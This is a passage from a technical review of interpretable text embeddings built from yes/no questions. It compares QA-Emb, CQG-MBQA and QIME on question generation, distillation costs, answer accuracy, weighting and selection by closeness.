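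The number of duplicates supports this, since prompts without clusters seem to produce the same questions repeatedly. The adapted QA-Emb also ran its prompt 5,000 times for ten questions each. Only 10,654 questions, or 21%, remained after removing duplicates, even though only pairs with a similarity above 0.925 counted as duplicates. Oda and colleagues kept 33% of the questions from their clusters with a stricter cut-off of 0.8.

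The comparison is not quite fair to QA-Emb, because its adapted prompt included sample questions from the original paper. Benara and colleagues designed those questions for sentences from first-person stories, so they are poor examples for a collection that also contains scientific abstracts and search queries.

Sun and colleagues had a language model select the best 10% to 90% of the adapted QA-Emb's questions, but no selection beat the full list. The smallest, with 870 questions, scored 63.71. The selection prompt asked for questions "general enough to apply to various texts", so the model may have favoured the generic questions that were causing the problem.

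Changing the encoder had a much larger effect than removing any part of the question generation. Replacing AnglE with GTE lowered the STS average to 72.18, and replacing it with Stella lowered it to 70.39, although both encoders do well on the standard benchmark when used on their own. The method uses the encoder to form the clusters, detect duplicate questions and supply the vectors from which small classifiers predict the answers. Changing the encoder affects all three steps at once, so any of them may have caused the drop.

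### Adding medical concepts

A general collection of texts produces general questions, which may be of little use to a doctor. In *QIME*, Tang, Lin and colleagues (2026) built a medical version. They randomly sampled 5 million of about 25 million PubMed paragraphs, embedded them with MedEmbed, a medical encoder, and grouped them into 2,500 clusters of about 2,000 paragraphs each.

The main addition is an ontology, an organised catalogue of the concepts in a field. Tang and colleagues use the Unified Medical Language System (UMLS), which merges many medical vocabularies and gives each concept one identifier. "Heart attack" and "myocardial infarction", for instance, are two names for the same entry. For each cluster, their system works as follows:

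1. A program called HunFlair finds the medical terms in all the paragraphs of the cluster.
2. The system links each term to its UMLS concept and collects the concepts into a list for the cluster.
3. Qwen3-30B, an open-weight language model, receives positives, hard negatives and easy negatives as before, along with the names and descriptions of the concepts on the list.
4. It generates ten questions, which must be about biomedical content such as diseases, symptoms, drugs or genes.

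The prompt also forbids questions about the article itself and gives "Does the article report results from a clinical trial?" as an example. Scoring and duplicate removal follow CQG-MBQA, with ten probes and a cut-off of 0.8, except that larger clusters may keep more questions. This leaves 8,855 of about 25,000 questions.

To measure what the ontology adds, Tang and colleagues generated the questions again without it and kept everything else the same. They did this for two ways of filling in the embedding. One uses trained classifiers to predict the answers, as CQG-MBQA does. The other, which gave the best results, records a 1 for 256 questions whose vectors are close to the text's and that don't overlap too much, without answering any of them.

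| Test | Classifiers, with ontology | Classifiers, without | Closest questions, with ontology | Closest questions, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieval (six datasets) | 32.15 | 30.94 | 41.10 | 37.69 |
| Clustering (five datasets) | 43.61 | 42.91 | 44.90 | 44.03 |
| Sentence similarity (BIOSSES) | 61.88 | 57.77 | 79.66 | 74.32 |

The ontology helps on all three tests, but the gains are less reliable than they look. About half of the best variant's retrieval improvement comes from one dataset of COVID-19 papers, where the score rises from 54.29 to 64.65. On another dataset, which involves difficult clinical reasoning, the score is slightly higher without the ontology. BIOSSES has only 100 sentence pairs, so a five-point difference there could be partly luck. The clustering gain is under one point.

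The ontology accounts for only a small part of QIME's lead over CQG-MBQA. With classifiers but no ontology, QIME already scores 4.5 points higher than CQG-MBQA on retrieval, and the ontology adds another 1.2. Those 4.5 points must come from the medical texts, the medical encoder and other changes such as the new prompt.

It's also unclear why the ontology helps. It supplies proper medical names, but it also gives the language model information about the whole cluster, since the list of concepts draws on all 2,000 paragraphs and not just the tiny sample of positives. A plain list of the cluster's most distinctive words might do nearly as well, which would be easy to test, and it would also work in fields that have no equivalent of UMLS.

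### Questions about form instead of content

Texts in a cluster often share a style or genre as well as a subject, and a question about any of these can satisfy the prompt. Oda and colleagues give several such questions from their system, including "Is the article likely to be used in academic settings or coursework?" The system answered yes to this question for a paragraph of advice about low blood pressure and for a seven-word search query on the same subject.

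Tang and colleagues give a medical example. The text describes a patient with lung cancer who came in with chest pain. A CT scan ruled out a blocked coronary artery and showed that the cancer had spread. These are the questions CQG-MBQA ranked highest for it:

- "Does the article discuss medical conditions or treatments?"
- "Is the article devoid of promoting extreme diets or quick fixes?"
- "Does the article provide factual information rather than anecdotal stories?"

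The correct answer to all three is yes, but none would help a doctor find similar patients. The example makes CQG-MBQA look worse than it is, because the list ranks questions by the classifiers' confidence, which is highest when the answer is obvious. More specific questions further down the list may also have got a yes.

The question about extreme diets shows how contrasting a cluster with its neighbours can produce a poor question. It probably came from a cluster of sober health articles whose neighbours promoted diets. It distinguishes those texts from each other, but almost all other texts are also free of extreme diets. Such a question can still get an acceptable quality score. If the answer is yes for all five positives, no for the three hard negatives and yes for the two easy ones, the question scores 1 − 2/5 = 0.6, the same as the echolocation question.

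QIME's ban on questions about form deals with much of this, though nobody has measured its effect separately, because the comparison without the ontology kept the ban. One drawback is that QIME is designed to avoid asking whether a paper reports a clinical trial, which a doctor may well want to know.

Its questions also have faults. For the patient with lung cancer, the top three include "Is there evidence of a bacterial infection affecting heart valves or cardiac tissue?", though nothing in the text suggests an infection. The question was chosen because its vector is close to the text's, so here a 1 means "related to this question" rather than "yes". Tang and colleagues describe the questions as semantically atomic, meaning each covers a single idea, but this one asks about valves or tissue, and another asks about "terminally ill or cancer patients". Their prompt, unlike CQG-MBQA's, has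 no rule against "or".

There is no count of these faults. Oda and colleagues inspected only a sample of their questions because there were too many to read.

### Questions that fit only the sampled texts

GPT-4o-mini sees only six texts from a cluster of 1,360, so it may base a question on a property that those six share by chance. If half the texts in a cluster have some property, the chance that six random ones all have it is one in 64. That is small for any one property, but a language model can consider many. Probing is meant to catch such questions, but as shown above, ten probes often miss them.

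Sun and colleagues' figures suggest that the problem may be serious. To train the answering model, they had GPT-4o-mini answer each of the final questions for 1,000 texts, half of them from the question's own cluster. If the questions fitted their clusters, at least half of the answers would be yes. In the tenth of the data set aside for testing, only 12% were (112,645 of 958,734). Even if every yes came from the question's own cluster, the average question would be true of less than a quarter of the texts in that cluster.

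Questions like that seem unlikely to have done well on five positive probes, so the sampling may have differed from the paper's description. If the description is right, a typical question picks out a small part of its cluster. It can still be useful there, but it doesn't summarize the whole cluster, which the prompt requires.

### Differences the encoder misses

The prompts contrast only texts from different clusters, with hard negatives taken from neighboring clusters, so no prompt requires a question that separates two texts in the same cluster. If the encoder gives similar vectors to "The doctor checked my heart rate this morning" and its negation, the two sentences will almost certainly be in the same cluster, and the method has no step for finding a question that tells them apart. A question generated for another cluster might still separate them by chance. Using more clusters would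 make the contrasts finer, but would be unlikely to separate two sentences whose vectors are nearly identical.

Duplicate removal can make this worse because it relies on the same encoder. "Does the article discuss diabetes in children?" and "Does the article discuss diabetes in adults?" differ by one word. If their similarity is above 0.8, one of them is removed, even though a doctor would need both.

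CQG-MBQA and QIME go through the clusters once and never return to texts that their questions fail to separate, unlike the label-guided search by Ludan and colleagues. Even without labels, a program could look for texts with nearly identical answers and have a language model check whether they mean the same thing. It would first need answers to thousands of questions for a large number of texts.

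## Answering thousands of questions at an affordable cost

The direct way to get the answers is to give a language model the text and a yes/no question. QA-Emb asks its 674 questions one at a time, which takes 674 calls for every ten-word fragment of a story. Benara and colleagues describe two ways to make each call cheaper. The first is to put the text before the question. A language model processes its prompt from beginning to end and can store the intermediate results, so the program can process the text once and reuse those results for all 674 questions. The second is to have the model generate only one token, the "yes" or "no". (A token is a word or part of a word, and providers charge by the token.) One of their prompts also asks for an explanation, but only after the answer, so the program can stop before the model writes it.

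Reusing the text saves the most computation when the text is long. Reusing a ten-word fragment saves little because it is about as short as the question. However, a second prompt also includes five worked examples that the program can store. Repeating all the paper's experiments takes about four days on 64 graphics processors.

Sun and colleagues put up to 20 questions in one prompt, and the model returns a numbered list of answers, so the program sends the text once per batch instead of once per question. But the answer to a question might depend on which others are in its batch, because the model generates each answer with the earlier ones in its context.

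### The price of 88 billion answers

MS MARCO, a collection used to test search engines, has about 8.8 million passages. Answering 10,000 questions about each passage requires 88 billion answers, or 4.4 billion calls to a language model if each call covers 20 questions. Sun and colleagues estimate that this would cost $244,551 with GPT-4o-mini and $7,278,566 with GPT-4o. They used October 2024 prices, which include a discount for work that can wait. GPT-4o-mini cost $0.075 per million input tokens and $0.30 per million output tokens, and the paper lists GPT-4o at $2.50 and $7.50.

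The paper puts the total at 1.5 trillion tokens, but its own dollar figures point to a larger number. If I and O are the input and output tokens in millions, then

0.075 × I + 0.30 × O = 244,551

2.50 × I + 7.50 × O = 7,278,566

The solution is about 1.86 trillion input tokens and 0.35 trillion output tokens. That is 424 input tokens and 79 output tokens per call. Each answer then takes four output tokens, about enough for a number, a full stop, a "yes" or "no" and a line break. So the dollar figures look sound, and the 1.5 trillion is probably a mistake.

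Prices in late 2026 don't change the total much. OpenAI charges $0.10 per million input tokens and $0.50 per million output tokens for GPT-6 Luna, the cheapest of its three GPT-6 models. Work that can wait costs half as much, according to Costbench's *OpenAI API Usage Pricing* (2026). With the same number of tokens, the job would cost about $180,000, made up of $93,000 for input and $87,000 for output. That is 26% less than in 2024, and the model is newer.

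A different prompt could save more. The same questions recur in millions of calls, so putting them before the passage would allow them to be stored and reused at a tenth of the normal input price. The model could also list only the numbers of the questions whose answer is yes. If a tenth of the answers are yes, that would cut the output by about 90%, although the model might miss some questions. The total would probably still be tens of thousands of dollars.

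The alternative is distillation, which means training a small model to reproduce a large model's answers. CQG-MBQA needs GPT-4o-mini's answers for only 1,000 texts per question. From these it trains a classification head for each question, a very small network that predicts the answer from the text's dense vector. The whole job then costs $41:

| Item | Cost |
|---|---|
| 10 million answers from GPT-4o-mini | $31.00 |
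| 36 hours of training on a rented graphics card | $2.88 |
| 90 hours of answering for MS MARCO | $7.20 |
| Total | $41.08 |

The card is an old GTX 1080 Ti, which costs $0.08 an hour. Direct answering costs about 6,000 times as much, and the ratio grows as more passages are processed, because the first two items are one-time costs. Another 8.8 million passages would add $7.20.

Distillation also makes a much better teacher model affordable. GPT-6 Astra costs 100 times as much as GPT-6 Luna, so direct answering with it would cost about $18 million, while the 10 million training answers would cost roughly $2,300. In November 2026, however, Oda and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini, and for only 100 texts per question. Their rebuilt version of CQG-MBQA, with 16,419 questions, needed 1.6 million training answers, which would have cost about $5 at the 2024 rate.

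### Two designs for the small model

Benara and colleagues distilled QA-Emb into RoBERTa, an encoder much smaller than the language models that supplied the answers. They gave it 674 heads, one per question, and fine-tuned both the encoder and the heads. To produce the training data, LLaMA-3 8B, an open-weight language model, answered all 674 questions about each of 154,004 ten-word fragments, giving about 104 million answers. The researchers trained on 80% of the fragments and used the rest to decide when to stop. The finished model answers all the questions in a single pass.

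CQG-MBQA leaves its encoder, AnglE, unchanged and trains only the heads. For a text x, AnglE produces a vector v of 1,024 numbers, and each head computes

h = ReLU(W₁v + b₁)

p = σ(w₂ · h + b₂)

answer = 1 if p > τ, otherwise 0

W₁ turns the 1,024 numbers into eight, and ReLU replaces any negative ones with zero. The second line combines the eight into one number z, and σ(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z)) converts it to a value between 0 and 1. The threshold τ is normally 0.5. Each question has its own weights W₁, b₁, w₂ and b₂.

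Each head has 8,209 weights, so 9,614 heads have 79 million, less than a quarter of AnglE's 335 million. Extra questions therefore add relatively little computing time. Going from 2,000 questions to 10,000 raises the time for MS MARCO from 48 hours to 90.

Because the encoder stays unchanged, anyone who has already stored AnglE vectors for a collection can run the heads on them without processing the texts again. A builder can also add a question later by training one more head, without affecting the others. Tang and colleagues use the same design for the version of QIME with classifiers, but their best version skips the answering step.

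However, a head can't use information the encoder has left out. If AnglE gives almost the same vector to a sentence and its negation, the head will almost certainly give both the same answer, even if GPT-4o-mini answered correctly every time. Fine-tuning the encoder, as in QA-Emb, lets it learn to keep such details if the questions depend on them. But a new question may then require more training of the shared encoder, which can change the answers to the old questions.

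CQG-MBQA trains its heads with a weighted cross-entropy loss. For one text and one question, the loss is

loss = −[w × a × log p + (1 − a) × log(1 − p)]

where a is GPT-4o-mini's answer (1 or 0), p is the head's output and w is 7.51. Suppose GPT-4o-mini answers yes and the head gives only 0.1. The loss is 7.51 × 2.30, or 17.3. The opposite mistake, giving 0.9 when the answer is no, has a loss of just 2.30. Without the weight, a head could get a low average loss by answering no nearly all the time. Sun and colleagues describe w as the ratio of yes answers to no answers, but it must be the reverse, since their test data contain 7.51 noes for every yes.

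The weight also changes what p means. Take a group of texts with nearly identical vectors, and let r be the share for which GPT-4o-mini answers yes. The average loss is lowest when

p = wr / (wr + 1 − r)

If r, the chance that GPT-4o-mini would answer yes, is 20%, the best output is 0.65 rather than 0.20. The output passes 0.5 when r exceeds 1/(1 + w), which is about 12%, so a well-trained head answers yes whenever r is above that threshold. It will miss few yeses but produce many false ones.

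### Why 96% accuracy can mislead

On texts kept out of training, the heads gave the same answer as GPT-4o-mini 96% of the time. Only 12% of the answers are yes, so a program that always answers no would agree 88% of the time. If only 5% were yes, that program would agree 95% of the time, so high agreement alone doesn't show that the answers are useful.

Precision and recall are more informative. Precision for yes is the share of the heads' yeses that GPT-4o-mini agrees with, and recall is the share of GPT-4o-mini's yeses that the heads find. Sun and colleagues report both, for their own questions and for those from their adapted version of QA-Emb:

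| | CQG-MBQA | Adapted QA-Emb |
|---|---|---|
| Share of answers that are yes | 11.7% | 16.8% |
| Accuracy of always answering no | 88.3% | 83.2% |
| Accuracy of the heads | 96% | 93% |
| Precision for yes | 0.74 | 0.72 |
| Recall for yes | 0.97 | 0.94 |
| Precision for no | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| Recall for no | 0.96 | 0.93 |

As expected from the weighted loss, the heads find nearly every yes, but about a quarter of the yeses they give are wrong. Their no answers are almost always right. The wrong yeses matter because people read the yeses two texts share to learn why the texts match.

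Precision would be lower still for texts with fewer true yeses. Suppose GPT-4o-mini would answer yes to 500 of 10,000 questions about a text. With the error rates from the test, the heads would answer yes to 485 of those 500 and to about 430 of the other 9,500, so 47% of their yeses would be wrong. Their accuracy would be 95.5%, barely above the 95% for always answering no. Precision may be higher in practice, because many of the test texts come from a question's own cluster or its neighbours, where mistakes are easy to make, and the heads may give fewer false yeses on unrelated texts.

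False yeses probably harm the explanation more than the similarity score. The heads' only input is the dense vector, so two texts with similar AnglE vectors will tend to get the same false yeses. These still raise the similarity score of the two texts, but they give the reader a wrong reason for it.

The distilled version of QA-Emb matched the larger model's answers 88.5% of the time on 4,594 ten-word fragments from two new stories. This figure is hard to interpret because Benara and colleagues don't report how many of the larger model's answers were yes. Most of the 674 questions probably get a no, since ten words can't be about many things at once. If only 10% of the answers were yes, always answering no would match 90% of them, more than the distilled model did. But the distilled model must have learned something useful, because its answers predict brain responses almost as well as the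 original ones do.

### How often the teacher is right

All these figures measure agreement with another model, not with the truth. If GPT-4o-mini is right 90% of the time and the heads agree with it 96% of the time, the heads could be right between 86% and 94% of the time. If they disagree with GPT-4o-mini equally often whether it is right or wrong, they are right about 87% of the time. Sun and colleagues didn't compare a sample of the answers with human answers, so the heads' actual accuracy is unknown.

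Benara and colleagues ran the broadest test of the teachers, using 54 yes/no datasets on topics ranging from sarcasm and spam to whether people in a disaster need shelter. The texts average more than 50 words and some exceed 1,000, so the task is harder than answering questions about ten words of a story. The models included Mistral 7B and LLaMA-3 8B, which supply QA-Emb's answers, and one from OpenAI. The paper lists GPT-3.5 among the models tested but names GPT-4 as the best performer. Average accuracy was fairly high but varied widely between datasets.

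Some of the failures may be caused by the questions themselves. In one dataset, the question is whether a text "is a more objective description of what happened", with no indication of what to compare it to. Other questions depend on judgment, such as whether a text contains irony.

The models did worst on "Is the input about math research?" because they answered yes for texts from other quantitative fields. This error would be hard to notice in an ordinary collection. Suppose 1% of the texts are about math research and 4% are about other quantitative subjects, and a model answers yes for both groups and no for the rest. It classifies 96% of the texts correctly, but four out of five of its yes answers are wrong. To expose this kind of error, a test needs many texts that almost qualify for a yes.

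Mistakes also appear in the examples that researchers chose to illustrate their systems. In the comparison of the cocoa and dark chocolate studies, CQG-MBQA answers "Is there a discussion on the role of food in human health?" with yes for one and no for the other, though both titles report health effects of eating or drinking cocoa products. In an example from Oda and colleagues, the system answers yes to "Is there a clear intent to explain a concept or process?" for the search query "what level is blood pressure too low", though the person searching wanted an explanation and wasn't giving one. We can't tell from these examples whether the teacher or the head made the mistake.

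Current models would probably do better than those in the 54-dataset test, which are from 2024 or earlier. But a better teacher would help only the systems that use it, and it wouldn't recover details missing from the encoder's vectors.

There is even less evidence on wording. None of the papers on the four main systems reports how often the answer changes when someone rephrases a question. Benara and colleagues tested the prompt around the questions with and without worked examples and found little difference in brain predictions, but they kept the questions the same.

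Asking the same question in two different wordings would directly test how reliable the answers are. CQG-MBQA discards thousands of questions because they closely resemble others, and a person could pick out 100 pairs that mean the same thing. Answering both versions for 1,000 texts takes 200,000 answers, which would cost less than a dollar at the 2024 rate. If the answers to "Does the text mention a place?" and "Does the text refer to a location?" often differ, a reader shouldn't put much trust in the answers to either question.

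### Yes/no answers or probabilities?

Turning a head's output into a yes or a no loses information. With a threshold of 0.5, outputs of 0.51 and 0.99 both become yes, while 0.49 becomes no. QA-Emb's main version doesn't use heads, but it keeps some of this information by averaging the answers from two language models and two prompts, so a question gets a fractional value when the answers differ.

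Probabilities usually work better than yes/no answers as inputs to a regression. The regression gives each question its own weight, and with probabilities, an uncertain answer has less influence than a confident one. In the chest X-ray study by McInerney and colleagues, probabilities gave a clearly higher AUROC. In QA-Emb's distilled model, they predicted brain responses slightly better.

Yes/no answers have an advantage over probabilities for comparing texts, because a no adds nothing to the similarity. With probabilities, thousands of small values add up, and the weighted loss makes them larger, so a question with a 2% chance of a yes gets an output of about 0.13. Suppose two texts each have an output of 1 for 300 of 10,000 questions and 0.13 for the rest, and no question has an output of 1 for both. Their similarity is 0.51 when computed from the outputs, but 0 when computed from the yes/no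 answers.

This need not spoil the ranking of text pairs, since unrelated pairs all get a similar boost, but a reader can no longer explain the score by listing the shared yeses. Reversing the effect of the weight helps, using

r = p / (p + w(1 − p))

This turns 0.13 back into 0.02, and the similarity of the two texts drops to 0.05.

Yes/no answers also take up much less space. A vector of 9,614 answers takes 1.2 kilobytes, compared with 38 kilobytes if the answers are stored as 32-bit probabilities. AnglE's dense vector of 1,024 numbers takes 4 kilobytes. For all of MS MARCO, the yes/no answers take 11 gigabytes, the probabilities 338 and the dense vectors 36. Benara and colleagues add that binary vectors are faster to search.

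A builder with enough storage could save the probabilities and try several thresholds later without running the heads again. Lowering the threshold adds yeses, but Oda and colleagues warn that if it is too low, the system may record a yes where a person would answer no. With the weight that CQG-MBQA uses, a threshold of 0.3 would accept a yes with only about a 5% chance of matching GPT-4o-mini's answer.

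## Making the answers separate similar texts from merely related ones

Even when every answer is correct, two texts on one topic can share most of their yeses and still say opposite things. Take three sentences and six questions:

- Text D: "The new drug lowered blood pressure in older patients."
- Text E: "The new drug raised blood pressure in older patients."
- Text F: "Seniors had healthier readings on the new medicine."

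| Question | D | E | F |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Is the text about health? | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2. Does the text mention a drug? | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 3. Does the text mention blood pressure? | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 4. Is the text about older people? | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 5. Does the text report an improvement? | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 6. Does the text report harm? | 0 | 1 | 0 |

D and F make much the same claim, and their similarity is 4/√20, or 0.89. D and E contradict each other, but they also share four yeses, so their similarity is 4/5, or 0.80. D and F score higher, as they should, but only by 0.09.

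If the list contains five versions of question 3, such as "Does the text discuss hypertension?", cosine similarity counts each one separately, which gives that question unintended extra weight. D and E share eight of their nine yeses and score 0.89, while D and F drop to 4/√36, or 0.67. The contradiction is now the better match, although the extra questions added no information. Five versions of question 5 would have the opposite effect, scoring D and E at 0.60 and D and F at 0.94.

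Filters that remove near-identical questions don't fully solve this. For the search query and the paragraph about low blood pressure, Oda and colleagues list four questions answered yes for both texts. Three of them ask, in different words, whether the text explains or teaches something. Another question is whether the text mentions accepted blood pressure thresholds, which the searcher wanted to know. The paragraph gets a yes and the query gets a no, so that question adds nothing to the score.

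### Training the heads on near misses

A classification head can learn a shortcut. Suppose a question asks about diabetes in children, and its training data are 300 texts with the answer yes and 700 random texts on other subjects. A head that merely recognises medical writing would get nearly all of them right. Builders therefore include hard negatives in this training data too, as they do in the prompts that generate the questions. For each question, the three systems with heads use these numbers of texts:

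| System | Question's own cluster | Neighbouring clusters | Elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| CQG-MBQA | 500 | 300 | 200 |
| QIME, version with heads | 300 | 500 | 200 |
| Hierarchical questions | 50 | 30 | 20 |

If the answer is no for all the neighbours, the head that recognises only medicine misclassifies half of QIME's training texts and 30% of those in the other two systems.

The source of the labels matters as much as the mix. Sun et al. and Oda et al. take their labels from a language model's answers, so a text from the question's own cluster can be labeled "no". This must happen often in CQG-MBQA, given how few of the answers are "yes". Such texts are the hardest negatives because they share the cluster's topic.

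Tang and colleagues mention annotated question-answer pairs in the main text, but in the appendix they simply call the 300 texts positive and the other 700 negative. If the cluster alone decides the label, a head learns to recognise the cluster instead of answering the question. In the earlier whale example, a text about bats would be labelled "no" for the echolocation question.

Oda and colleagues use 100 texts. A head trained on those texts would have about 12 yes answers to learn from if the yes rate were 12%, as in CQG-MBQA. None of the three papers compares different mixes, so nobody knows how much the hard negatives help the heads.

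There is better evidence for encoders. Mohr, Dujany and colleagues (2026), in *Principles of Concept Representation in Sentence Encoders*, trained an encoder on 3.3 million pairs of synonyms, or of terms and their definitions, from the dictionaries WordNet and Wiktionary. They made hard negatives by rule, for example by inserting "not" into a definition or replacing a word with its antonym. The two trained versions in this table differ only in whether they used hard negatives:

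| Test | Untrained on the pairs | Matching pairs only | With hard negatives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right definition among the top ten | 0.552 | 0.657 | 0.651 |
| Telling matching from non-matching pairs (AUROC) | 0.718 | 0.769 | 0.961 |
| Telling a definition from its negation (AUROC) | 0.470 | 0.528 | 0.984 |

Hard negatives made the encoder far better at rejecting near misses but left its search results almost unchanged. One likely reason is that searching dictionary definitions seldom requires choosing between a definition and its negation. The gains in the last two rows may be smaller elsewhere, because the same rules produced the hard negatives for training and for the negation test. Each version had only one training run.

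The result also depends on the loss. In the main version, a separate term lowers the score of each hard negative. Mohr and colleagues also tried treating hard negatives like any other wrong answer in the contrastive loss (explained below). In a closely related model, this raised the share of right definitions in the top ten from 0.654 to 0.666, but lowered the AUROC for negations from 0.980 to 0.798. Hard negatives may therefore help ranking with some losses.

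Mohr and colleagues changed the encoder itself, so these gains may not carry over to heads on an unchanged encoder. But such a head can weight the numbers in a vector differently from cosine similarity, so it may recover some distinctions that cosine similarity misses.

### A learned weight for each question

If duplicates act as accidental weights, one can choose the weights deliberately instead. Benara and colleagues did this in a small retrieval test of QA-Emb. They used 4,000 queries from MS MARCO and the 5,210 documents that answer them. GPT-4 wrote 2,000 questions from its general knowledge of search queries, and a program reworded them slightly to fit documents. LLaMA-3 8B then answered every question for every query and document, giving about 18 million answers.

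A quarter of the queries served to learn one number per question, wᵢ, which multiplies the answer before the similarity is computed:

similarity of x and y = Σ wᵢ² aᵢ(x) aᵢ(y) / √(Σ wᵢ² aᵢ(x) × Σ wᵢ² aᵢ(y))

In the example above, giving questions 5 and 6 a weight of 2 and the rest a weight of 1 lowers the similarity of D and E from 0.80 to 0.50 and raises that of D and F to 0.94. Five copies of a question, each with a weight of 1/√5, count exactly as much as one copy with a weight of 1. The score is still readable because each shared yes adds a known amount.

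Benara and colleagues say that the learned number can change an answer's sign as well as its size. But if the same number multiplies the answer for both texts, as in the formula, the sign cancels, so a shared yes can never lower the similarity.

They scored the other 3,000 queries by mean reciprocal rank. A query scores 1 if the first relevant document is at the top of the results, 1/2 if it is second and 1/10 if it is tenth, and the final score is the average over all the queries. Recall is the share of the relevant documents that appear in the first one or five results.

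| Method | Mean reciprocal rank | Recall, first result | Recall, first five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bag of words | 0.37 | 0.28 | 0.42 |
| QA-Emb | 0.45 | 0.34 | 0.50 |
| BM25 | 0.77 | 0.69 | 0.82 |
| BM25 and QA-Emb together | 0.80 | 0.71 | 0.84 |

On its own, QA-Emb is much worse than BM25, even with so few documents to search. The questions seem to add something that word matching misses, but the gain of 0.03 is small, and each score has a standard error of about 0.01. There is no result for QA-Emb without the weights, so the test doesn't show how much they helped.

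The way Benara and colleagues trained the weights may have held them back. Their loss has two parts:

loss = −10 × (similarity of a query to its own documents) + (similarity of the query to the other documents)

Suppose both parts of the loss are averages, and a question with the answer yes for every text gets an enormous weight. All similarities are then close to 1, and the loss is about −10 + 1 = −9. An embedding that separates the documents well, with similarities of 0.8 and 0.2, has a loss of −7.8, which is worse. Minimising this loss can therefore favour the generic questions that the weights ought to suppress. It also treats all the other documents alike, whether they are closely related or on an unrelated subject.

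Even with a better loss, each question has the same weight for every text. "Does the text mention a dose?" may be decisive when comparing two medical texts and irrelevant when comparing two recipes, but its weight has to be a compromise between the two.

### Switching on only the closest questions

QIME's best version chooses the questions separately for each text and needs no heads. The encoder MedEmbed turns the text x and each question qⱼ into dense vectors h(x) and h(qⱼ). The system computes

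sⱼ = cos(h(x), h(qⱼ))

and records a 1 for the k questions with the highest sⱼ and a 0 for all the others. With k = 256, that is 2.9% of the 8,855 questions. Every text has exactly k ones, so the similarity of two texts is simply the number of questions they share divided by k.

Near-identical questions have similar vectors, however, so if one of them is close to a text, the rest probably are too. Tang and colleagues deal with this through maximal marginal relevance (MMR), which picks the questions one at a time and takes into account those already picked. They describe the method in words. In its standard form, with S as the set of questions picked so far, the next question is the one with the highest value of

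λ × sⱼ − (1 − λ) × (highest similarity of qⱼ to any question in S)

They set λ to 0.7. Suppose the system has to pick three of four questions for text D, and their similarities to the text are:

- blood pressure: 0.80
- hypertension: 0.78
- older patients: 0.70
- effects of a drug: 0.65

Choosing by closeness alone picks the first three questions, two of which are nearly the same. MMR also starts with the blood pressure question. If the hypertension question has a similarity of 0.75 to it, its value is 0.7 × 0.78 − 0.3 × 0.75 = 0.32. The question about older patients, with a similarity of 0.30 to the blood pressure question, gets 0.40 and is picked next. If the drug question's highest similarity to the two already picked is 0.40, its value is 0.34, so it is picked third, ahead of the hypertension question.

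Tang and colleagues compared all three ways of filling in the embedding on the same set of questions:

| Test | Heads | Closest questions | Closest questions with MMR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieval (six datasets) | 32.15 | 38.03 | 41.10 |
| Sentence similarity (BIOSSES) | 61.88 | 75.60 | 79.66 |
| Clustering (five datasets) | 43.61 | 44.88 | 44.90 |

Retrieval improves at both steps on all six datasets. MMR makes almost no difference to clustering, probably because clustering only has to sort texts by topic, so several questions about the same topic do little harm. Tang and colleagues tried values of k from 8 to 1,024. Performance usually peaked around 128 or 256, then levelled off or fell slightly.

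The heads can produce any number of yes answers, so the comparison with them changes two things at once. Keeping only the 256 questions with the highest head outputs would show how much of the gain comes from fixing the number of yes answers.

It is also unclear how much the questions themselves contribute. Two texts with similar MedEmbed vectors will share many of their closest questions, whatever those questions ask. The embedding by Wang and colleagues compares each text with 500 anchor texts. They choose the anchors by farthest point sampling, which avoids redundancy by repeatedly adding a text far from all those already chosen. In the same tests, this embedding scores 39.13 on retrieval and 79.30 on BIOSSES, close to QIME's best version, even though some of the anchors are personal anecdotes that have little to do with medicine. Still, the questions must matter to some extent, since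 those generated with the ontology gave better retrieval.

### When a 1 no longer means yes

In this version of QIME, a 1 means that a question is "highly relevant" to the text, even if the answer is no. "The scan showed no blocked artery" is probably close enough to "Does the patient have a blocked artery?" to get a 1, and a doctor who reads that 1 as a yes would believe the opposite of what the report says. Texts D and E would probably get nearly the same 1s. The number of 1s is also fixed, so even a nine-word sentence gets 256 of them, and it's hard to believe that the answer to so many medical questions is yes.

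The negation test by Mohr and colleagues supports this objection. Before training on the dictionary pairs, their encoder had an AUROC of 0.470, so it scored the negated definition above the correct one slightly more often than not. The encoder was a general-purpose one, not MedEmbed, and the test compared terms with definitions instead of texts with questions. But choosing questions by closeness depends on the same kind of similarity, and MedEmbed has no published result on such a test.

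One argument for the method is that a search for blocked arteries should often find reports that rule out a blockage, so relevance may be the better basis for retrieval. The heads also depend on an unchanged encoder, so they can have the same problem. Training the encoder on negations would probably help, but it can worsen other results. In the experiment by Mohr and colleagues, the share of paraphrased noun phrases whose match the encoder ranked in its top ten fell from 0.704 to 0.656.

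Tang and colleagues don't report how often the answer to a selected question is yes. Checking this with a language model for 1,000 texts would take 256,000 answers and cost about 80 cents at the price Sun and colleagues paid in 2024. A search tool could also run the check when someone opens a result, and show only the shared questions whose answer is yes for both texts. That would make the explanation more accurate, but the questions shown would no longer add up to the score.

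### Learning readable dimensions from pairs of texts

Dense encoders learn what counts as a match from pairs of texts, and recent work applies the same kind of training to dimensions that people can read. Bouchacourt and Brison (2026), in *Explanations that Transfer*, use a sparse autoencoder for medical search. Theirs keeps only the k largest values in its feature vector z and rebuilds the dense vector x from them. Its loss is

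L = L_rec + λ × L_NCE

L_rec is the squared difference between the original and rebuilt vectors, so it is low when z preserves the information in x. (λ here is the weight of the second term and has nothing to do with MMR.) L_NCE is a contrastive loss called InfoNCE. For one query, with s⁺ as its similarity to a relevant document and sⱼ as its similarity to each of the others, it is

L_NCE = −log [ exp(s⁺/T) / (exp(s⁺/T) + Σⱼ exp(sⱼ/T)) ]

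T is a constant called the temperature. Suppose T is 0.1 and the similarities are 0.6 for the relevant document, 0.5 for a near miss and 0.1 for an unrelated document. The loss is 0.32. Without the near miss it would be 0.007, so training changes the dimensions almost entirely because of the document that is related but wrong. This is the main difference from the loss that Benara and colleagues used.

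Bouchacourt and Brison trained the autoencoder on 1,400 labelled queries from CURE, a collection of clinical questions and passages. On test queries from the same collection, the original embeddings from the encoder BGE had an nDCG@10 of 53.06. A trained version of them with no limit on active features reached 61.87, and versions with 128 or 256 active features scored at least 94% of that, or about 58 or more. Results on CURE were much worse without the contrastive term. This is relevant to systems such as *Xetrieval* (2026), which learns its features from the reconstruction error alone and has a language model describe them afterwards.

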